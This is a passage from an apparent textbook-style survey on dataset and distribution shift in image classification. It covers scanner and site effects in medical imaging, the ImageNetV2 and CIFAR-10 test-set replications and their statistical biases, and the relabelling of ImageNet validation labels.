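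Resizing removes some of the clues to an image's source. In Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiment with web photographs, it lowered the networks' accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points. But it often leaves many other clues. Zech and colleagues resized every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, and their network still identified the hospitals almost perfectly. The original Camelyon17 slides also had nearly equal resolutions, 0.23 to 0.25 micrometres per pixel.

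Reducing every image to the resolution of the worst scanner can erase small signs of disease. If a specialist centre has both the sharpest scanner and most of the patients with early tumours, resampling will remove the most detail from the images that contain those tumours.

### Normalising brightness and colour

Intensity normalisation puts images on a common brightness scale. A simple version replaces each pixel value x with

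z = (x − m) / s

where m is the mean of the image's pixels and s is their standard deviation. If a new scanner records everything 20 units darker, x and m both fall by 20 and z stays the same. This would fix the imaginary classifier that missed tumours because of a darker scanner.

The method assumes that differences in overall brightness come from the equipment. But pneumonia can brighten a large part of the lungs on an X-ray, and subtracting the image's mean brightness then removes some of the evidence of disease. Using one average per hospital avoids this for individual patients but creates a similar problem between hospitals. If a third of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and almost none do at another, part of the difference between the two averages is due to disease.

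Stain normalisation does the same for tissue slides. Software estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, then redraws the slide in the colours of a reference slide. Tumours often have densely packed cell nuclei, which take up more of one dye, so the software can treat a slide full of tumour as if the laboratory had stained it too heavily. According to Koh and colleagues, such methods work reasonably well in at least some contexts.

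Putting images on a common scale is often not enough to prevent a model's performance from dropping at new sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model that classifies the edges of breast masses, for example as smooth or spiky. They rescaled the brightness of images from every site to a range from 0 to 1. The AUC was 0.95 on images from Duke University, where the training data came from, but 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the software company iCAD. Two other models trained on the Duke data had similar drops.

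Moffett and colleagues did not test the models without rescaling, so we can't tell how much rescaling helped. The results also don't show that equipment caused the drops. Most of the Duke test images came from GE machines and all the Emory ones from Hologic machines, but the patients' ages differed too. Differences in labelling probably also contributed. One radiologist labelled all the Duke masses, while several labelled those at the other sites, and radiologists often disagree about a mass's edges. At Emory, performance fell less for predicting whether a mass was cancerous, a task whose labels came from biopsies.

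### Statistical harmonisation

Researchers can also correct the measurements they extract from images, such as the thickness of a brain region. A common method is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007 for gene data. It describes a patient's measurement y at site i as

y = α + xβ + γᵢ + δᵢε

Here α is the overall average and xβ is the effect of known traits such as age. The site adds γᵢ to every measurement and multiplies the remaining variation ε by δᵢ. After estimating these quantities, ComBat removes the site's contribution:

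y* = (y − α − xβ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + xβ

When a site has few patients, the estimates of γᵢ and δᵢ are unreliable, so ComBat stabilizes them by using information from all the measurements at that site.

ComBat assumes that a site only shifts and stretches each measurement, and that its patients differ from those elsewhere only in the traits listed in x. The second assumption is more dangerous. Suppose x omits disease status, a measurement is 100 in healthy people and 120 in sick people, and two hospitals have identical scanners. At hospital A 90% of patients are sick, and at hospital B 10% are. The averages are 118 and 102, and ComBat would treat the difference of 16 as a scanner effect. After the correction, a sick patient at A and a healthy patient at B would differ by only 4 units instead of 20. If everyone at A were sick and everyone at B healthy, the correction would remove the difference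 entirely.

Analysts can prevent this by including disease in x. Sick and healthy patients differ by 20 within each hospital, so ComBat would then correctly attribute the difference to disease. This requires both kinds of patient at every site, as well as each patient's diagnosis, which a diagnostic model is supposed to predict. If researchers use the test patients' diagnoses to correct the test data, they leak the answers into the inputs and inflate the score.

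Sometimes the effects of equipment and biology can't be separated. Koh and colleagues point out that cells can multiply because of a richer growth medium or a change in their growth genes. A correction that removes the effect of the medium may also remove that of the genes.

When the same case is measured on several machines, any difference must come from the machines rather than from disease. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes a correction learned from a single tissue slide scanned on several scanners. It reduced the distance between a network's features for matching images by 16.3–38.5%, depending on the network and the test. In some settings, simpler corrections did about as well, including one based on each scanner's average.

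Smaller distances don't guarantee better diagnoses. A correction that gave every image the same features would reduce the distance to zero but destroy all signs of disease. In one setting, the corrected features still allowed 99.74% accuracy in a retrieval test, so the correction had evidently not made every image's features the same.

Unlike rescanning a slide, collecting matching X-rays of patients on machines from different manufacturers is impractical. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) proposes adjusting images from a new scanner until an existing disease classifier labels them correctly, while preserving their general appearance. This approach needs labelled images from the new scanner. It is also risky if nearly all of that scanner's patients are sick, because the adjustment could reduce errors by making every image look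 diseased.

### Augmentation

Developers can make the training images more varied instead of making images more alike. Augmentation randomly changes their colour, brightness or sharpness during training so that the network learns to ignore these properties. It relies on the random changes covering the differences between real machines and not affecting the correct label.

Koh and colleagues report that Tellez and colleagues (2019) closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals with specialised colour augmentation, using a dataset from the same slides as Camelyon17-WILDS. The WILDS leaderboard has one track that forbids colour augmentation and another that allows it, to keep such gains separate from those of general training methods.

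Augmentation doesn't estimate anything from a hospital's patients, so an unusual share of sick patients can't bias it as it does ComBat. But if tumours tend to stain darker than healthy tissue, random darkening trains the network to ignore a real sign of cancer. Augmentation removes only the clues that developers think to vary, so random changes in brightness would not have stopped Zech and colleagues' networks from recognising the metal tokens.

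### Correcting the model's output

A change of equipment can leave a model's ranking of patients intact but shift all its scores, so that the old decision threshold no longer works. Roschewitz and colleagues correct the scores without changing the images or the model. Their method needs scores from a reference dataset and from unlabelled cases on the new scanner:

1. Find the share of new cases that score at or below a given score, s.
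2. Find the reference score with the same share of cases at or below it.
3. Replace s with that reference score.

The corrected score is F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), where F is the share of cases at or below a score. Suppose 10% of reference patients score above the threshold of 0.5, but on a new scanner 10% score above 0.7. The method turns 0.7 into 0.5, so the model again flags 10% of patients. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

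The method was tested on a breast cancer model with mammograms from three unfamiliar scanners. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rose from 0.295 to 0.651 on one scanner. It hardly changed on the other two (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640) or at the two held-out Camelyon17 hospitals. In these cases, the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity without improving their sum. For mammograms, 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction.

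The method assumes that the AUC does not fall on the new scanner and that prevalence is about the same as in the reference data. Suppose a perfect model flags the 5% of reference patients who are sick. At a hospital where 34% of patients are sick, the corrected model would still flag only 5%, missing 29 of every 34 sick patients. If the new prevalence is known, developers can resample the reference data to match it. If the cause of the shift is unknown, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against applying the correction automatically.

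*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a commercial model on British breast-screening data. With its original threshold, the model would have recalled nearly half of the women for further tests. A new threshold reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the model's recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold.

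Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's model alongside normal care at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect decisions. They had set its thresholds mainly with scans from 2016. When the trial began in late 2023, the AUC was still 0.98, but the model recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the researchers changed the thresholds, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

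New equipment was probably one cause. In older data, the model had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. But Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in the patient mix and in the human readers' behaviour. They reset the thresholds using recall rates because most cancer outcomes were not yet known. This method, like matching the distribution of scores, can fail when prevalence changes. If cancer becomes more common, the recall rate should rise, and raising the threshold to lower it again would make the model miss some of the additional cancers.

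## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set by its original protocol, from 2019

Benchmark researchers have tried to build new test sets by repeating every step used to make an old one. If models score equally well on both, their accuracy probably doesn't depend on the particular images in the old set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most widely used image benchmarks, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every model they tested scored lower on the new images than on the old ones.

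### Filtering images by agreement

ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched for each class's synonyms on image search engines. Many results were unclear or irrelevant, so the makers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the class. An image entered the dataset if enough workers chose it, and the threshold varied by class.

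*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without knowing the other classes in the dataset. All of them could therefore accept "ball" as the label for a photograph of a dog with a ball.

The standard version has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so Recht and colleagues set out to rebuild that part. For each class, they

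1. searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, mostly for photographs from the year after the original collection ended;
2. showed workers grids of 48 images, with some original validation images mixed in, and asked them to select those containing the class;
3. calculated each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers (at least ten) who chose it;
4. sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1;
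5. drew ten new images with the same distribution across the bands.

They matched the bands separately for each class because agreement varied so much between classes. Workers nearly always recognised African elephants, but many thought that "nail" meant a fingernail.

The researchers selected 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2, from 208,145 candidates. The average selection frequency of these images was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images in the same tasks. The researchers removed wrong images and near-duplicates by hand, and ran no models on the images until they had finished. This manual check raised accuracy by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop in accuracy.

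CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Its makers had students select them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed by search keyword. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images to their keywords and chose about 2,000 new ones with nearly the same mix. Matching the mix was important because, for example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the students and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had.

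### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the models, with their rank among all those tested.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
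| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

The top ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new test set, a drop equal to about five years of progress, even under a more lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses.

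The old accuracy predicts the new one closely. In percentages, the fitted lines are

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

On CIFAR-10, a model with an original accuracy of 90% should therefore lose about 11 points on the new images, scoring about 79%, while one with 98% should lose only about 5, scoring about 93%.

### Three parts of the gap

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A_S be a model's accuracy on the original test set and A_D its accuracy over the whole distribution from which that set came. A_S′ and A_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. Then

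A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, which arises when developers repeatedly pick whatever scores best on the old test images, as in the Alzheimer's studies that compared many pipelines. The second is the distribution gap, a real difference between the two sources of images. The third is sampling error in the new test set.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed one point.

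Each point that models gained on the old images came with more than one point on the new ones. This is evidence against adaptivity as the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because adaptivity should have left later models, which had the most tuning, with little gain on the new images. Recht and colleagues also ran five-fold cross-validation on CIFAR-10's training data with three models. One scored 93.6% on the original test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the folds, but only 84.9% on the new test set. So the old test images were not unusually easy compared with others from the same collection.

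These results don't exclude every form of overfitting. If tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the fitted line would be lower but no flatter. The cross-validation is also evidence against such uniform inflation, but it is weaker evidence because developers tune their models to fit the training data too.

That leaves the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidate images to see how much the selection matters.

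| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original bands (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same source and went through the same check for wrong labels, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them, about the range between the worst and best networks developed since AlexNet in 2012. The difference between the sets is a selection shift, like the one that raised the imaginary diagnostic classifier's score when the benchmark's makers dropped disputed scans.

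But measured selection frequency can't explain the main result. The original images averaged 0.71, slightly below ImageNetV2's 0.73, yet models scored almost 12 points higher on the originals.

On CIFAR-10, direct tests found little difference between the old and new test images. A network trained to tell them apart was right at most 53.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set raised a model's accuracy on the rest from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the first report on the replication, took this as evidence against a large shift. The 2019 paper added that the model might have been unable to learn the new distribution. Both tests were weak, since the first used only 3,200 training images and the additions in the second made up 2% of the training set. The results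 would also fit a new test set with a few more difficult images of many kinds, because a network would struggle to detect such a difference and a few extra training examples wouldn't make up for it.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching that explains the odd result for selection frequency. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would choose it. The candidates from Flickr had not yet passed any filter, so most of them probably had lower true frequencies than ImageNet's images. A candidate chosen by seven out of ten workers was therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 70% than an ImageNet image with the same result.

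Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. True selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The frequencies in ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β). The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), so if α and β are both 2, the mean is 0.5 for the pool and 0.6 for ImageNet.

By Bayes' rule, if k of n workers choose a pool image, its expected true frequency is (α + k)/(α + β + n). If seven of ten workers choose it, that is 9/14, or 0.64. For an ImageNet image with the same result, it is 10/15, or 0.67. Collectors who treat the two images as equivalent therefore replace the ImageNet image with one that tends to be less clear.

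If the collectors match the measured frequencies exactly, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the pool's distribution

With ten workers, the shares are 10/14 and 4/14. The new set is 71% the intended distribution and 29% unfiltered pool, with an average true frequency of

0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.571

The collectors' own measurements would average 0.6, as intended, because they used those measurements to do the matching. The shortfall would show up only in measurements from new workers. With 40 workers per image, the intended share rises to 91% and the average to 0.591, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

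Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the researchers accepted only workers with good records. This should have little effect on the comparison, since the workers didn't know which set an image came from.

The data from 2019 show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they used some workers' answers for the matching and the other workers' answers to check it, the first group's average was 2 to 3 points too high.

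To correct the gap, they reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

adjusted accuracy = Σ P(correct∣s, ImageNetV2) × P(s∣ImageNet)

where the sum runs over the possible selection frequencies s. This is importance weighting with s as the only variable. Using the 40 workers' answers directly reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those answers are noisy too, so the reweighting had a weaker form of the bias it was meant to remove. A standard correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, brought the gap down to 4.6 points. A model that estimates the true frequencies and allows for the noise brought it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 either way.

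The last figure depends on the curves the researchers chose to fit, but it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. In all three estimates, selection frequency accounts for about half of the gap or more. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from other differences between the images, or from noise that the model leaves out, such as some workers selecting more images than others regardless of class. Also, two groups of workers, years apart, approved the original images, and their standards may have differed. Only the second group approved the new images.

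The correction also changes the slope of the ImageNet line, from 1.13 in this set of models to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Accuracy gains on the old images still carry over in full to the new ones, so there is no sign of severe overfitting. But the gains are no longer clearly larger on the new images than on the old.

### Harder for models, but not for trained people

On both accounts, ImageNetV2 contains more images that are difficult for models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they are also difficult for people. Five people trained for the task first labelled 40,000 images from the two sets with all the classes that applied, then took the 1,000-class test. Their accuracy was the same on both sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, people beat the best model by 4 percentage points on the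 original images and by about 10 on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues had seen a similar result on CIFAR-10, where nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones.

A lower selection frequency therefore doesn't mean that a careful person can't recognise the object. Engstrom and colleagues' correction accounts for much of the gap, but it doesn't explain why models do worse on these images when trained people don't. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters as possible reasons, but don't test them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people and models on distorted images. As the distortion increases, the models' accuracy broadly follows people's, with differences that depend on the type of distortion. Human agreement is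 thus only a rough guide to which images models misclassify.

### Images with several valid labels

Another possible cause is the scoring. A model that answers "dog" for a photograph of a dog with a ball is marked wrong if the official label is "ball". If ImageNetV2 has more such images, accuracy will fall even if the models recognise objects equally well in both sets.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of 315 models on ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet test set. With the official labels, accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When they accepted any valid label, the gap was 0 to 11 points. They also took as many predictions from each model as the image had labels, and averaged the scores so that each group of images with the same number of labels counted equally.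 On that measure, the gap was 0 to 6 points. They concluded that, on average, the models do as well or better on ImageNetV2.

The results don't support a conclusion that strong. Even with any valid label accepted, only 78 of the 315 models came within one point of their original accuracy, and on the third measure only four did. The definition of that measure is also unclear. Under the printed formula, a model that got all nine labels wrong on a nine-label image would still score at least 98% on it, yet the best models' published scores on a companion test are around 70%.

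The larger problem is that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. For the original images, the researchers used an earlier relabelling in which annotators chose from eight proposed labels. For ImageNetV2, they used labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), where annotators chose from 20. The longer list gave annotators more chances to add valid labels, and each added label gave models another correct answer on ImageNetV2 but not on the original images. By this count, 48% of the new images and 16% of the old ones have several valid labels. When Shankar and colleagues had the same people label 1,000 images from each set, the figures were 34.4% and 30.0%.

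Annotation shift between the two sets of labels may therefore have caused much of the narrowing. Multiple labels probably explain part of the original gap, but a reliable estimate would require one group of annotators to relabel both sets of images by the same procedure. Shankar and colleagues came closer to this, and the models they tested still did worse on the new images.

### Why the scores fall on a line

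Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a network's accuracy on the test set is

Φ((skill − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, turns accuracy into a linear function of skill. The transformed accuracies on any two test sets therefore lie on a straight line, however difficult the sets are.

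Suppose σ is 1 for both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A network that scored 60% on the old set then scores 46% on the new one. One that scored 80% falls to 69%, and one that scored 95% falls only to 90%. The drop shrinks near the top of the scale, which resembles the steeper line for CIFAR-10, where most networks scored above 90%. A slope above 1 can thus come from harder images alone, and mild overfitting could be present without bringing it below 1. (Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.)

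In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across many datasets and more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 99.5% on the CIFAR-10 replication. They also found lines for satellite images from later years and for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the architecture moved a model along the line but not off it.

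Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error had not predicted this, since it allows models to lose very different amounts of accuracy.

Developers can also use the line to judge methods for handling shifts. A method that improves accuracy on both test sets may only have moved the model along the line, as ordinary improvements do. To count as more robust than ordinary training, it should put the model above the line.

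In another test of why accuracy drops, Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, but never on CIFAR-10, to classify old and new CIFAR-10 images. These networks had not been fitted to the old images. They lost less accuracy on the new ones than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from training on the original dataset's peculiarities and partly from the new images being harder for current methods.

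The pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The line also fit poorly for one split of the wildlife photographs in WILDS, and for CIFAR-10 images with independent random noise added to each pixel. It explained only 44% of the variation with that noise, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

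Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution accuracy when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A linear relationship between the two accuracies under one shift therefore does not guarantee the same relationship under another. ImageNetV2 is good evidence that a better ImageNet model will also do better on similar photographs, but it is little evidence of how models will compare on data from a new hospital.

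### What a matched protocol can establish

A replication can show whether model rankings hold on new data and whether years of tuning have made progress on a benchmark illusory. The results for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were reassuring on both questions. Replication can also show how much a score depends on details that nobody recorded. ImageNet's creators had not published their agreement thresholds, and even with those, Recht and colleagues could not have rehired the annotators who worked on the dataset from 2010 to 2012.

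However, following the same steps does not guarantee the same distribution. Two datasets that match on a measured property can differ in its true value, or in anything the collectors did not measure. A lower score on a replication is therefore not enough to show that models overfitted the original test set. Equal scores cannot show that the original was sound either, because a faithful replication repeats the original's faults, such as leaving out photographs on which workers disagreed.

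Recht and colleagues advise dataset makers to publish their collection code as well as their data, and to give annotators a standard test so that later teams can compare their own annotators with the originals. They also recommend keeping a second test set from the original collection hidden for several years. A drop in accuracy from the public set to the hidden one would suggest overfitting, since both would come from the same distribution. Because test sets are small, their makers can also hire expert annotators, who can correctly label difficult images that would otherwise be dropped because crowd workers disagreed about them.

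Engstrom and colleagues advise replicators to write down a statistical model of the whole collection process, including the noise in each measurement, because such a model revealed the bias in ImageNetV2. Their experiments also suggest the simpler precaution of matching images with one group of annotators and checking the match with another.

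## Relabelling test sets, from 2020

While Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new photographs, other researchers kept the old photographs and relabelled them. A model's predictions stay the same, so if every image remains in the test set, any change in the model's score comes from the labels. The change equals the share of images on which the new labels make the model's prediction correct minus the share on which they make it incorrect. The meaning of the change depends on what was wrong with the old labels.

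Random label errors shrink the differences between models but tend to preserve their ranking. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the imaginary diagnostic classifier's score from 95% to 86%, and it would lower a 90% classifier's score to 82%.

Systematic errors shared by the training and test labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose annotators mislabel the same kind of case, 10% of the total, in both sets. Classifier A has learned to repeat their error on all of these cases and is right on the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 100% on the test set. Classifier B repeats the error on only half of these cases and is right on all the others, so its true accuracy is 95%, and it also scores 95%.

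Annotation shift occurs when the labelling rule differs, such as the rule for when a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, even if there are no labelling errors. Relabelling can remove random and systematic errors, but it may introduce an annotation shift if the new annotators follow a different rule.

### Collecting new labels

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph. ImageNet's makers avoided this problem by asking workers to confirm or reject one proposed class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, instead let raters compare several candidates. They relabelled the 50,000 validation images as follows:

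1. They collected candidate labels from 19 models and always included the original label.
2. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 images. With these as a reference, the researchers found six models whose proposals included 97.1% of the correct labels. Using only these six reduced the average number of candidates per image from 13 to 7.4.
3. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. This left 24,889 images to check.
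4. Five raters judged whether each candidate was present in the image, with at most eight candidates on the screen at once.
5. The researchers combined the five answers with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's error rates along with the labels. Suppose a careful rater says yes to 90% of the labels that are present and 10% of those that are absent, while two careless raters say yes to 60% and 40%. A yes from a careless rater multiplies the odds that the label is present by 60/40, or 1.5, and a no from the careful rater multiplies them by 10/90, or 0.11. If the odds start even and both careless raters say yes but the careful one says no, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.25. The label is therefore probably absent, although two of the three raters accepted it. Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method alternates between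 estimating the labels from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the labels.

The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because no label was accepted for them. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

Keeping labels that matched every model's prediction halved the work. But if the models had learned a systematic error from the training labels, their predictions would match the same error in the test labels, and no rater would see the image.

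### Searching for suspect labels

A cheaper approach is to have people check only the labels that a model disputes. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a way to find them, and Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. It works in four steps:

1. For each example, get the class probabilities from a model that did not train on that example.
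2. For each class, average the model's confidence in that class over the examples that carry its label. An example probably belongs to a class if the model's confidence in that class is at least this average.
3. Count how often each given label occurs with each probable class, and turn the counts into proportions. The share of examples whose label and probable class differ is the estimated error rate, ρ.
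4. Out of n examples, flag the ρ × n with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class.

For example, if the method estimates that 1,000 photographs include 40 dogs labelled "cat" and 20 cats labelled "dog", ρ is 6% and the method flags 60 photographs. It uses a separate average for each class because a model may be less confident about some classes than others. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This is a simplification, since blurred images are probably harder to label.

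Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags as errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets, with estimates ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw. In ImageNet they found 2,916 errors, about 6% of the labels.

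Experts also reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which raises the estimate for the whole validation set to about 20%. However, most of the images with problems showed several valid classes, including the one on the label. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to a different class. Estimates of ImageNet's error rate therefore depend heavily on what counts as an error.

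In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that no method for detecting wrong labels was best in every setting. The most reliable one averaged a network's predicted probabilities over the whole of training, then measured how far the average for the most probable other class exceeded the average for the given label. This method uses networks' tendency to learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels.

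### ImageNet scores with new labels

The table shows how ReaL changed the accuracy of some of the models Beyer and colleagues tested. The last row gives the accuracy of the original labels, treated as a model's predictions.

| Model | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels | 100% | 90.0% |

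By 2020, the best models matched the new ReaL labels more often than the original labels did. Accuracy gains on the original labels had also become less meaningful. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

Beyer and colleagues found that the stronger models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk too, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. The official label usually came from the search term that found the photograph, and it often doesn't name the most prominent object. If it did, the models' preference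 for it could be legitimate.

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models using the original and then the corrected labels, and the overall ranking hardly changed. But on the 1,428 images for which most workers preferred one particular alternative to the original label, NASNet fell from first place with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set if such images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

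The way the researchers found these images may have skewed that result in favour of some models. They used ResNet-50 to flag suspect labels and propose alternatives, so for most of the 1,428 images the original label was wrong and ResNet-50's prediction was right. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second, and similar models may have benefited too.

### ReImageNet

In August 2026, a group in Prague published the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators labelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes and studied its images before writing a definition of each class. The annotators then drew a box around every object they noticed from the 1,000 classes. They could see suggestions from two models but were free to ignore them.

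The group had expected to settle the rules in advance, but new problems kept appearing, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The group repeatedly revised its definitions and added tags for toys, drawings and reflections. Annotators were at first supposed to label every visible object, and they ended up zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the context. The number of labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the group limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. In a second phase, still under way at publication, annotators reviewed finished images using the final rules and suggestions from stronger models.

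About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000. Volkov and colleagues report that only 14.9% of images have several classes under ReaL, and attribute their own higher figure to the early instruction to label everything. The count depends on the labelling rule as well as the care taken.

The next table covers the images that contain at least one class.

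| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |

The supervised models, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, gained at most 1.2 points, while the multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. This narrowed GPT-5.4's deficit to EVA-02 from 18.8 points to 13.7. It also changed the order of models with similar scores. Two other models that learned to match images with text, SigLIP and SigLIP2, overtook DINOv3.

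EVA-02 gained very little even though the new scoring accepts more answers, probably because it had often predicted the official label on images where that label was wrong, and so lost nearly as many points as it gained. On images with a single class that differed from the original label, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%.

### Models trained on the old labels

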